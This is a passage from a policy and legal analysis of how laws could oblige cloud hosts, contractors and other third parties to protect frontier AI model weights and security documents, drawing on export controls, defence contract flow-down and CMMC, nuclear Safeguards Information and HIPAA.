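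> Protected information is nonpublic information that a person received in confidence from a frontier developer, or produced while working for one, and that contains (a) all or a substantial part of the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, any altered copy of that model, or another model the regulator has named because tests show similar capabilities; or (b) details of security plans, access paths, unrepaired vulnerabilities, training methods or ways to defeat safeguards, where the regulator has listed that type of document after finding that disclosure would significantly increase the likelihood of theft or serious misuse.

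This draft protects model weights without requiring a finding that their loss would cause harm, because few files are so clearly dangerous to lose and a host should not have to judge the danger. It protects documents only if the regulator finds that their loss would cause harm.

If a contractor fine-tunes a client's closed model on legal documents, the new copy has slightly different weights, but a thief would gain nearly everything the original offered. The draft covers this as an altered copy, and 4E091 would have covered it too, since the operations used to train the original still count. "Altered" also includes compressed copies, which engineers make by rounding the weights to shrink the file. Some fine-tuning produces only a small add-on file that does nothing without the original model. The draft would not cover that file, which seems right unless the add-on reveals something sensitive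 about the client.

Distillation means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model may take a thousandth as much computation to train, so a simple threshold like the FRONTIER Act's would miss it. The bureau tried to close this gap in 4E091. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data generated by a single closed model, the operations that trained the closed model counted too. A model trained with 10^23 operations would therefore have been above the threshold if half of them used the answers of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, but far below it if only 5% did.

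Read literally, that rule would also have covered a modest customer-service chatbot trained on a frontier model's replies. The draft instead relies on capability tests, which are more accurate but slower and more expensive. The draft also does not cover an ordinary customer who distils a model through its public service, because that customer received nothing in confidence. The developer would have to rely on its terms of use or other laws.

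The draft covers only nonpublic information, so it excludes weights that are already public. The bureau made a similar exclusion, partly because it judged that the benefits of open-weight models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being, and partly because it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, set out the case for restricting open weights. Restrictions could make it harder for hostile states and would-be makers of biological weapons to build on American models. But they could also slow safety research and push investment abroad, and the risks would remain if other countries kept publishing weights.

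Developers in other countries have kept publishing model weights. In July, US government evaluators judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to be about level with an American model released about six months earlier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. If a rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, as 4E091 did, closed weights would lose protection within a year or so of release. The draft leaves out this second exemption because an attacker who has a model's weights can use them to search for prompts that defeat its safeguards, and those prompts may also work on newer models from the same developer. The exemption would be reasonable if the only concern were what a thief could do with the stolen model itself.

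Weights should count as "nonpublic" until the developer chooses to publish them, even if a thief has posted them online. A host that received the weights in confidence should still have to guard them after someone else leaks them. The draft does not cover strangers who find the file online, because nobody gave it to them in confidence. A rule binding everyone who downloaded Meta's LLaMA after it leaked in 2023 would have been hopeless to enforce.

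**A training insight an employee remembers.** Suppose an engineer at a contractor learns that a certain order of training data makes a client's model much better, then moves to a rival. Export law can cover such knowledge because it defines technology to include intangible information. The draft would cover the insight if the regulator had listed that type of method, but it would be hard to prove that the engineer disclosed it rather than working it out again. Secrets are also hard to distinguish from ordinary professional skill, and a broad rule could stop people from changing jobs. Courts already decide such disputes case by case under trade-secret law. A cautious drafter would limit the rule to written or recorded details and leave remembered knowledge to existing law.

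**Vulnerability reports.** A penetration tester finds a hole in a developer's login system. Until someone repairs it, an intruder could use the tester's report to break in, so the report belongs on the regulator's list. The tester must still be able to send it to whoever can make the repair, which may be a software supplier whose other customers have the same hole. To allow for this, the export-law entry just before 4E091 exempts "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from some of its controls. The draft needs a similar exemption, and protection should normally end once the repair is in place. An independent researcher who finds the same hole without the developer's help owes no duty under the draft, though hacking laws may apply.

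An evaluator might find that an unreleased model gives substantial help with making a pathogen. The prompts and answers need protection, but the finding may be what legislators and the public most need to know, and the developer has a commercial reason to call it sensitive. The draft protects only details, so the evaluator could report the conclusion without breaking this rule, though a confidentiality agreement might forbid it.

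The FRONTIER Act handles the same conflict differently. It would require developers to publish the results of their risk assessments but let them redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers would have to justify each redaction publicly and send the government a full copy. Members of the public could also report serious incidents to the government in confidence. Both provisions would be worth adding to the draft, as would a clause from the presidential order on classified information that forbids officials from classifying anything to conceal a crime or avoid embarrassment.

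### Information that is secret from birth

The draft applies only to people whom a developer entrusted with something. American law contains one much broader model. Officials normally have to decide to classify a document, but Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person is a private citizen who works it out from library books.

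The government tried to enforce this doctrine against a magazine in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist, had pieced together the design principle of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and public sources, and *The Progressive* planned to print his article. In *United States v. Progressive*, the government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together before. A federal judge, with evident reluctance, issued a preliminary injunction. Before an appeals court could rule, a Wisconsin newspaper printed similar material. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November. The decision binds no other court, and it gives little reason to rely on such orders, since the secret came out within months.

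Zhang and Henderson suggest that the doctrine could already apply to some AI models. If openly published weights contained nuclear weapons information that users could extract, the weights might be born secret. If a closed model filtered its answers, perhaps only the forbidden answers would be born secret. This reading is plausible but untested. It covers only nuclear information, and nothing in the Act would make a model's weights secret because the model was good at hacking.

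### Free speech and computer code

Congress could pass a "born secret" law for AI, but the First Amendment would make it hard to defend. Courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. It failed to meet a comparable standard in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher, who favour strong controls on AI, think that licensing model releases would be easier to defend than classification if companies had adequate procedural protection.

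Much depends on whether weights count as speech. The nearest precedents concern software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, could be protected expression. The panel did not extend this to object code, the version that machines run. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

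In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that judges should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that code can express ideas but allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did.

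Mark and Scher argue from these cases that weights are probably unprotected, because they instruct a machine, as object code does, and nobody reads them to learn what another person thinks. They consider training algorithms different, since engineers write them down, discuss them and teach them. In comments to NTIA, the Abundance Institute, a think tank, also likened weights to object code but concluded that people who want to publish them have a protected interest in doing so. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has argued that there is no general right to distribute weights. Mark and Scher seem to have the stronger argument about the weights themselves, but no court appears to have decided the question, and a researcher who published weights so that others could check a result would make a sympathetic defendant.

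If they are right, the draft's legal risk is lowest for weights and highest for training methods, because training methods are ideas that people explain to each other. The security benefit of protecting training methods is also the hardest to prove.

### Whether an agency could act alone

A president who asked an agency to issue the definition under existing law, without waiting for Congress, would face legal obstacles. The nuclear regulator could not issue it, because under section 146 of the Atomic Energy Act it can restrict information only where a statute grants it that power. Other agencies are in much the same position, since they have only the powers Congress gives them. The Supreme Court has also made ambitious readings of old statutes riskier. Since 2022 it has required clear permission from Congress for rules of great economic and political importance, and in 2024 it ended judges'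 deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher conclude that new AI controls of this kind need a new statute.

Export law is the main exception, and the government has been stretching it. The bureau created 4E091 without new legislation, but sending a file of weights abroad is at least recognisably an export. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two models, went further. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the letter treated the models themselves as controlled technology and access to them over the internet as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

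The November rule on chips raises a similar doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had asked Congress for a law extending its authority to remote access, and then issued the rule without one. A court could take the request as evidence that the bureau knew it lacked the power.

Export law covers sending technology abroad and releasing it to foreign nationals. Even when read broadly, it does not give the Commerce Department general power to tell an American cloud company how to guard an American developer's weights stored in Virginia. A duty for domestic holders, with its own definition of the protected information, almost certainly needs an act of Congress.

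### Confidence and publication

A serious argument for a broad publication ban is that a duty limited to people who received material in confidence does not bind a stranger who obtains a leak, and by then the harm may be permanent. The bureau defended its strict policy on export licences for weights by writing that even one diversion could pose extreme risks. If a leaked file could help thousands of people attack hospitals, it seems odd to restrain the contractor who lost it but not the website that distributes it.

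Courts have been much more willing to enforce promises of confidentiality than to stop publication. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer hand over the profits of a book because he had broken a promise to submit his writing for review, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified information. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), it allowed a source to recover damages from newspapers that had broken a promise to keep his name secret. People who have made no such promise have stronger rights to publish. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in the recording.

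The distinction also has practical grounds. A host or evaluator agrees to conditions in exchange for access, knows what it has received, and can decline the work. Most of its duties, such as locking rooms, keeping logs and managing accounts, would involve conduct and little speech. A court enforcing the draft against a careless cloud company would therefore probably never have to decide whether weights are speech. A journalist or rival researcher has not agreed to any conditions and may not know that the information is protected.

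The precedents do not fit perfectly. Snepp had worked for the government and signed an agreement with it, while an evaluator signs with a private company, and the Court decided his case without hearing oral argument. A duty of secrecy imposed by statute is also harder to justify than one a person agreed to, particularly if it keeps a contractor from revealing a developer's misconduct. The draft would be easier to defend if it required every holder to acknowledge the duty in writing before getting access and expressly allowed disclosures to the regulator and to Congress.

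## Deciding whether contracts with the developer are enough

California's law, New York's law and the EU's AI Act all put the duty to secure weights on the developer and leave the developer to bind its suppliers by contract. The usual method is flow-down, in which a regulated firm writes its own security duties into its contracts with suppliers and may require them to do the same with theirs. Anyone who wants the law to bind suppliers directly has to show what flow-down cannot achieve.

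Regulators have good reasons to start with the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI rules should attach to the large companies that build the most powerful systems, which in the United States means five to ten firms. A regulator that supervises a whole company can ask how it handles secret training methods and guards against sabotage by insiders, matters that a rule about individual models might miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think the government is short of technical expertise, which is a reason not to spread its few experts across hundreds of suppliers.

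### How flow-down works in US defence contracts

The US Defense Department has used flow-down to protect unclassified information for about a decade. The standard clause is *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). It applies mainly to Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) that the department gives a contractor, or that the contractor creates or receives while doing the work.

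Suppose the Navy sends a shipbuilder the drawings for a pump. The shipbuilder must meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard with 110 security requirements, on every system of its own that holds the drawings. If it wants to store them with an outside cloud company, it must "require and ensure" that the company's security is equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies. The shipbuilder must report a cyber incident to the Department of Defense within 72 hours of discovering it. It must also keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give the department's investigators access to equipment if they ask.

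The shipbuilder then hires a machine shop to make the pump's housing. The shop needs the drawings, so the shipbuilder must put the same clause in the subcontract, changing only the names of the parties. The clause also requires the shop to include it in any subcontract that involves sharing the drawings, such as one with a heat-treatment firm. If someone hacks the heat-treatment firm, that firm reports directly to the department and gives the report number to the shop. A supplier that never sees protected information, such as a caterer, ordinarily does not need the clause.

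An AI developer could use most of these terms in its own contracts, but it would lack the government's power to enforce them. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A subcontractor that causes a false claim can also be liable. If a data-labelling firm breaks its contract with an AI developer, usually only the developer can sue, and the developer may prefer to settle quietly.

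### From self-attestation to outside checks

The clause gave contractors until the end of 2017 to meet the standard, and the department mostly took their word that they had. In July 2019, its inspector general reported that the contractors it audited did not consistently use required safeguards such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication.

Since late 2020 many contractors have had to give the department a score for how well they meet security requirements. A firm starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it misses, so the score can fall as low as −203. Jacob Hill of Summit Seven, a cybersecurity company, said in GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* that government assessors had visited contractors with high reported scores and found that they deserved 100 or 150 points fewer. A firm that reported a perfect score would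 then deserve between −40 and 10. Hill was describing a pattern rather than reporting a statistic, and his company has an interest in strict rules.

In August 2026, Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported that defense contractors were questioning their own scores even as the scores reached a record high. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, found much the same pattern in surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell security services to contractors, so their surveys are weaker evidence than the inspector general's audit, but the results are consistent with it.

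A recent settlement shows how a contractor can fail to check its cloud supplier's security. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that two aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, stored protected documents with an outside cloud company from February 2023 to October 2024 without making sure that it met the FedRAMP-equivalent standard. The government also alleged missing security plans and inaccurate self-assessments, but it did not identify a break-in. The companies settled, so no court tested the allegations. The contractors paid, rather than the cloud company, because they were responsible for checking that it met the standard.

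The department responded to unreliable self-assessment by establishing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, which it revised in 2024. The revised programme has three levels. Contractors at Level 1, which covers less sensitive information, assess themselves. Level 2 covers CUI and usually requires an assessment by an approved outside firm every three years. Government assessors carry out the assessments at Level 3. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), the department expected 35% of defence companies to need an outside assessment at Level 2 and only 2% to be able to assess themselves at that level. If a prime contract required an outside assessment, subcontractors that handled CUI would need one too.

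A rule in the Federal Register (2025) required contracting officers to check a company's CMMC status before awarding a contract. Companies at the two higher levels could win work with a conditional status, which gave them up to 180 days to meet the remaining requirements. Phase 1, which relied mainly on self-assessment, began in November 2025. Phase 2, with routine outside assessments, was due to begin on 10 November 2026.

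The outside checks also had problems. An inspector general's audit concluded that the department had not properly checked whether assessment firms were eligible before authorising them, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026). In March, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticised the department in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) for not planning for a possible shortage of assessors. About 80,000 contractors needed Level 2, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*.

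### The suspension of CMMC and its costs

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2 and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme. The Department of War's official announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), says compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. The department kept the self-assessments and said that government assessors would still visit some contractors and that the clause remained binding. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that a memo of 3 September then told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from existing contracts as well as open solicitations.

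Cost estimates vary widely. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) mentions a figure of more than $7 billion for small businesses. The figures for individual companies come from the Small Business Administration, a senior defence official and the owner of a very small firm, who testified at a House hearing covered in MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

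| Cost per company | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $593,800 | Small Business Administration | Small firm that needs an outside assessment |
| About $388,600 | Small Business Administration | Small firm that may assess itself |
| About $150,000 | Department estimate, cited by Under Secretary Michael Duffey | Average Level 2 compliance |
| Just under $200,000 | Quote to SmartCert, a firm of five people | Preparation, outside assessor and any repairs |

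The Small Business Administration's two figures differ by about $205,000, which is a rough estimate of how much outside checking adds to the cost. On those figures, roughly two-thirds of the cost would remain without outside checking, because companies would still have to meet the standard and document their work. The comparison is imperfect because the firms allowed to assess themselves probably differ from the rest.

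Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in late October the task force set out short- and medium-term steps for fixing the programme. Lyndon Lattie, SmartCert's chief executive, told the House hearing on 18 November that the task force saw clearer marking of CUI as the best way to reduce the number of companies that bear these costs. Phase 2 was still on hold then. Canada, by contrast, will start adding outside assessments to some defence contracts in spring 2027, according to MLT Aikins' *New Cyber Security Certification For Defence Suppliers* (2026).

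The suspension also tests whether private contracts can sustain a standard after the government stops requiring it. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey taken in the summer by Redspin, an assessment firm. Only 23.3% of the prime contractors who responded were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, and 39.5% were still deciding. This is mild evidence in favour of flow-down, but many of these companies had spent years preparing for a government rule and may expect it to return.

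### Four premises for direct duties

The argument for regulating outside holders directly has four premises:

1. Outside holders carry a material share of the risk.
2. The developer cannot see or correct that risk well enough.
3. A theft would do more harm than any contract could recover.
4. A regulator could do better.

All four conditions must be true of the same holder. If a labelling firm is careless but the developer can easily supervise it, a new law adds little. Customers might be unable to supervise a cloud company, but if the company is already very secure, a regulator may have nothing to improve.

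### How much of the risk lies outside

Larkfield, the hypothetical developer with two clouds and six vendors, can show how the risks add up. The breach rates here are invented for illustration. Suppose that in any year the chance of a breach is 2% for Larkfield, 1% for each cloud and 3% for each vendor, and that the breaches are independent, so one does not make another more or less likely. To find the chance of at least one breach, multiply together each party's chance of avoiding one, and subtract the result from 1:

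1 − (0.98 × 0.99² × 0.97⁶) ≈ 0.20

So Larkfield has about a 20% chance that at least one of the nine organisations will suffer a breach that year. If better security halves the vendors' rate to 1.5%, the figure falls to about 12%:

1 − (0.98 × 0.99² × 0.985⁶) ≈ 0.12

The 20% figure is a weaker case for regulating vendors than it looks, because it is the chance of any breach and most vendors never hold weights. A thief who breaks into Larkfield's auditor, for example, gets documents, not weights. Only three vendors on Larkfield's corrected inventory can reach weights: the incident responder, the penetration tester and the sign-in supplier.

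| Organisations counted | Chance of at least one breach | Same, with vendors' rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield, both clouds and all six vendors | 20% | 12% |
| Larkfield, both clouds and the three vendors that can reach weights | 12% | 8% |
| Larkfield, both clouds and the sign-in supplier only | 7% | 5% |

Larkfield cuts the relevant risk from 12% to 7% by removing the responder's and the tester's access, which they no longer need. Halving the breach rates of all three vendors would cut it only to 8%. Larkfield can remove the access without a new law. The 7% overstates the chance of losing the weights, because an intruder at the sign-in supplier would still have to create an account, find the files and copy terabytes of data without anyone stopping the transfer.

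It is also unrealistic to assume that breaches are independent. Several vendors may use the same flawed software library, and then their breaches will tend to happen around the same time. If each vendor's breach rate stays the same, this makes a year with at least one breach less likely but a year with several more likely. Documents stolen from one company can also help a thief break into another, as reportedly happened with Mercor and Claude Mythos Preview.

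There is a reasonable case that the developer should tidy up its own accounts before anyone regulates its suppliers, but that would still leave cloud providers with the weights, which they need to do their work. In the last row of the table, outsiders still account for five of the seven percentage points if one simply adds the individual rates. The true proportion could be quite different, because nobody appears to have published breach rates for frontier developers and their suppliers. The premise is plausible for cloud providers and outside administrators, and much weaker for vendors that hold only documents.

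### What a developer can see and correct

A developer has considerable power over a small supplier. It can demand an inspection before signing, make the supplier's staff work through accounts that it controls, and end the contract if something goes wrong. Meta suspended its work with Mercor soon after Mercor was breached. On this view, a developer that fails to supervise its labelling firm has chosen not to, and the law should penalise the developer.

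When the supplier is a large cloud company, it has more bargaining power than the developer. Computing power is scarce, and moving a frontier model to another provider can take months and require engineers to rewrite software for different chips. The cloud company also has thousands of other customers and could not let each of them inspect its buildings and question its staff, so it normally offers standard terms and summaries of outside audits. It may also be a competitor, as Amazon is to the developers whose models it hosts. A developer can ask for special protection but has little hope of verifying that the company provides it.

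The largest developers may be an exception. A developer that spends tens of billions of dollars on computing can negotiate its own terms, and a cloud company has a strong reason to keep it as a customer. But the developer's contracts are secret, so a regulator cannot tell whether it has used its bargaining power to get better security or lower prices. Smaller frontier developers have much less bargaining power.

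The defence clause partly avoids this problem by relying on FedRAMP. A shipbuilder does not need to persuade a large cloud company to accept the shipbuilder's security rules, because the main providers already meet a common government baseline in order to win federal business. AI developers could ask providers for FedRAMP approval too, but FedRAMP was not designed with foreign states stealing model weights in mind.

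Contracts also give the developer less control over its suppliers' own suppliers, such as the labelling firm's staffing agency, because it has no agreement with them. The defence clause helps by requiring suppliers at every tier to report incidents directly to the government. A developer could write a similar term into its contracts, requiring every subcontractor to report to it directly, but it would still learn only about incidents that subcontractors had noticed and were willing to admit.

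### Harm that a contract cannot recover

If a supplier breaks its contract, a court can order it to compensate the developer, but the people harmed by a stolen model are not parties to that contract. The supplier's liability is also usually limited, and cloud contracts commonly cap damages at about a year's fees. A small vendor could go bankrupt long before it paid for the loss of a frontier model.

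Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals a developer's weights from a host. The theft would cost the developer $600 million, of which the host would have to repay at most $50 million, and would cause $4 billion of harm to other people. A new security system would halve the chance of theft and cost $5 million a year.

The host would save only $250,000 a year in expected damages, so it would not buy the system on its own. The developer could offer to pay, but together the two companies would save only $3 million a year (half of 1% of $600 million). That is less than the system costs, so no contract between them would make it worth buying. Everyone else would save another $20 million a year, so society would gain far more than the system costs. These figures are also invented. If the system cost $2 million, an ordinary contract would be enough.

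Whether contracts are enough therefore depends on how much of the harm the developer itself would suffer. Weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, and it could lose customers, investors and government contracts if they were stolen. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), sets out this argument and adds that several developers have voluntarily published security plans. Suppliers also have reputations to protect, which may matter more to them than any damages.

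In reply, Mitch and colleagues point out that developers are racing one another. A company that slows down to improve security may lose ground to one that does not. Former employees of leading developers have described a lax approach to safety and security. After a theft, the developer still has its own copy, so it loses only exclusivity. That loss may fade sooner than the danger to other people.

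Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, adds that commercial companies cannot be expected to defend themselves against a determined foreign intelligence service. This point is more persuasive, because even a company that cares a great deal about its weights can find it unprofitable to defend them against the most capable states. It applies at least as strongly to a host, for which the weights are one customer's files among many. But Arnold's remedy, which would include government-audited data centres and personnel clearances for high-risk models, goes well beyond what this point alone can justify.

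A legal duty would not solve the problem of compensation either, because a regulator cannot collect a $1 billion fine from a vendor worth $10 million. Regulation would have to improve on contracts by making holders take precautions before a theft and checking that they do.

### Whether a regulator could do better

The history of CMMC is a strong reason not to assume that a regulator would improve on contracts. The government had clear authority over its own contractors, a published standard and several years to prepare, yet it suspended routine outside assessments before they were due to begin. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, has argued that an assessment shows only whether a company complies at one moment, and that compliance is not the same as security. The Cyber AB's *Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden RFI* argues that nothing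 can replace third-party verification. The Cyber AB accredits the assessors, so it would lose a great deal if the department disagreed.

Much of CMMC's trouble came from its size, and a rule for AI weights could be far smaller. Five to ten American developers, their main cloud hosts and a few other companies with administrator access would total dozens of organisations, perhaps a hundred, compared with 80,000 defence contractors. Government inspectors could visit that many themselves, but they would need rare technical skills. Mitch and colleagues studied security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, as well as the defence clause, and found that regimes work less well when the responsible body lacks expertise or resources.

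**Small vendors leaving.** Allison Giddens, co-owner of a manufacturer in Georgia, told the November hearing that defence contractors risk losing specialist suppliers, such as heat-treatment firms, that cannot meet the security requirements. AI developers could lose small evaluation firms in the same way, and the remaining firms might be larger and less independent. Giddens also said that her suppliers often need complete drawings, because drawings with details removed are useless. Most evaluators and labelling firms, however, can work inside the developer's systems without keeping a copy of anything important. A rule that covered only those who hold weights or can administer the systems around them would exempt most small vendors.

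Large cloud providers already have to comply with many security schemes, and another could add paperwork with little extra protection. But contracts also duplicate requirements. A host that serves five developers may face five sets of security terms and five annual reviews, which one government inspection could partly replace. This would work only if the regulator accepted existing evidence, such as a FedRAMP assessment, wherever it covered the same requirements.

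**Blurred responsibility.** If both the developer and its host have a legal duty to protect the same weights, each may assume that the other is watching. A developer might also stop checking a host once the government had approved it. As Davies said, "you can outsource the work, but you can't outsource the risk". The defence clause makes a subcontractor report its own incidents without releasing the main contractor from its duties. An AI law could divide responsibility more precisely, making the host responsible for its buildings, machines and staff, and the developer responsible for the accounts it creates and its choice of host.

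The argument for a direct duty on Larkfield's two cloud providers is strong, because they hold copies of the weights, resist inspection by customers and are few enough for a regulator to visit. The sign-in supplier is a harder case. It can create accounts with access to the weights, but it probably serves thousands of ordinary businesses, and Larkfield could reduce the danger by requiring a second approval that the supplier does not control. Larkfield can supervise the labelling and evaluation firms through its own accounts, so for them it should be enough to have a fixed flow-down clause that requires incident reports to go to the regulator as well as to Larkfield.

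## Choosing a legal form for duties on third parties

A legislature that binds Larkfield's two cloud providers directly must specify what triggers the duty. The law could bind anyone who has the protected information, or anyone who does a certain kind of work for a developer. It could let a regulator name the companies it will supervise, or it could require companies to have a licence to hold weights. Regulators in other fields have tried all of these, and each tends to miss different holders.

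### A duty on anyone who has the information

An any-holder duty applies to anyone who has the protected information, licensed or not. The clearest example is the US regime for Safeguards Information, which covers details of nuclear plant security protected under section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act. The regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, covers this information "in the hands of any person, whether or not a licensee" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

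eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information* sets out what that person must do. Anyone who produces, receives or acquires the information must prevent unauthorised disclosure and maintain a system for protecting it. A consulting engineer who receives a reactor's guard plan therefore answers to the NRC as well as to the plant's owner. The NRC can also impose extra requirements on a particular holder by order, without writing a new regulation.

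The NRC often notifies important holders individually. In 2007 it wanted reactor designers to study what would happen if a large airliner hit a plant, and planned to give them details of such an impact. An NRC order named four suppliers, Westinghouse, GE Hitachi, Mitsubishi and AREVA, and limited the data to people who needed it and met the commission's conditions. The NRC's *Order Imposing Safeguards Information Protection Requirements* extended the conditions to anyone, licensed or not, who obtained the information from anyone else.

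In other cases the NRC could not name everyone. It addressed its *Order Issued Imposing Requirements for the Protection of Certain Safeguards Information* (2004) to companies with certain quantities of radioactive material and to "All Other Persons Who Obtain Safeguards Information" of the kind described in the order. Some of those people may have had no notice except the order's publication in the Federal Register. The commission still combines naming parties with describing a class of people. PolicyRisk's *NRC Tells Blue Energy to Boost Nuclear Secrets Protection* (2026) describes a March order that bound Blue Energy by name, along with everyone who sought or obtained access to the information the order specified.

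The NRC takes action against companies without a licence. Its *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Non-Licensees* lists serious cases since 1996 against contractors, subcontractors and holders of other NRC approvals. In 2000, the NRC issued a notice of violation to Numanco, a Tulsa company, for discriminating against a radiation protection technician who had engaged in legally protected activity. In 2020, it cited NAC International, which designs storage casks for spent fuel, for using the wrong method to justify a design change. The records list no fine in either case, and neither involved Safeguards Information. The cases show that the NRC will pursue contractors, but not that it enforces the secrecy rule well.

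US transport law is slightly narrower. *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023) places duties on "covered persons", who include airlines, airports, port operators, their contractors, and others with authorised access. Covered persons must share the information only with people who need it and tell the government promptly if they learn of a leak. A passenger who finds a security plan on a seat is probably not a covered person, whereas the nuclear rule would apply to someone who "acquires" a guard plan in the same way.

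The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) enforces the rule with civil penalties. An older version of TSA's *Enforcement Sanction Guidance Policy* set the top range for an airline at $26,900 to $37,377 per violation. TSA raised its maximum penalties in December 2025, according to Eckert Seamans' *TSA Adjusts Civil Monetary Penalty Amount for Inflation*. Penalties of this size might worry a consultant but would be trivial for a large cloud company.

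A broad duty can also apply to people who do not know about it. In 2003 the TSA sent its air marshals a text message that cancelled some overnight missions and had no secrecy marking. Robert MacLean, a marshal who thought the plan was dangerous and illegal, told a reporter. The TSA fired him in 2006 and formally decided only afterwards that the message had been sensitive security information. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a whistleblower law protected him, because only a statute, not an agency's regulation, could remove that protection. MacLean was a federal employee, but a contractor's engineer who received an unmarked file could be just as unsure of the rules.

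An AI statute could require anyone who receives protected information in confidence, whether from a developer or another holder, to keep it from unauthorised people and report any loss. This would cover Larkfield's incident responder, whose disk images everyone had forgotten, and the labelling firm's staffing agency, which has no contract with Larkfield. The duties would have to be simple, because they would apply to both a cloud company with thousands of engineers and a translator with one memo. To avoid surprising people, the law could require that the information be marked and that recipients sign an acknowledgement, and penalise only holders who knew, or plainly should have known, what they had.

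### A duty that comes with the work

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, imposes duties based on the type of work an organisation does. It originally bound hospitals, insurers and a few similar organisations. Their outside suppliers, called business associates, had obligations only under their contracts, so the government could not penalise a billing company that lost a hospital's records.

Congress voted in 2009 to make business associates directly liable, and the Department of Health and Human Services fully implemented the change through a rule that most of them had to follow by September 2013. A business associate is now anyone who creates, receives, maintains or transmits patient information on behalf of one of the original organisations. Any subcontractor that a business associate passes the information to becomes a business associate too, however many contracts separate it from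 the hospital. The definition even covers a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key.

The status depends on what the company does, so the company cannot avoid it by failing to sign the required contract. The company is accountable to the department's Office for Civil Rights for its own security and for improper disclosures. It must also report a breach to its customer, which informs the patients and the department.

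Enforcement against these suppliers started slowly. The office announced its first settlement with a business associate in June 2016, almost three years after the compliance date. Catholic Health Care Services, which managed nursing homes in Philadelphia, paid $650,000 after someone stole an unencrypted phone containing records of 412 residents. The office has since settled with at least ten others. In 2018 it collected $100,000 from the receiver of Filefax, a records-storage company that had already gone out of business, so closing down does not necessarily end a holder's liability.

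Even the largest cases have produced small payments. In 2014 the FBI warned CHSPSC, which served a chain of hospitals, that hackers were in its systems, but the hackers kept access for about four more months. They took records of more than six million people. CHSPSC settled in 2020 for $2.3 million, less than 40 cents per person.

Hospitals remained responsible after their suppliers became directly liable. In 2016 Oregon Health & Science University paid $2.7 million in a case partly about storing patient records with a cloud company without the required agreement. Direct liability also did not guarantee good security among suppliers. Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, had owed direct security duties for years when criminals broke into it in 2024 through a remote-access system without multifactor authentication. The breach exposed the records of about 190 million people. The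 2013 change gave the government more companies to pursue, but we cannot tell from the settlements whether it reduced breaches.

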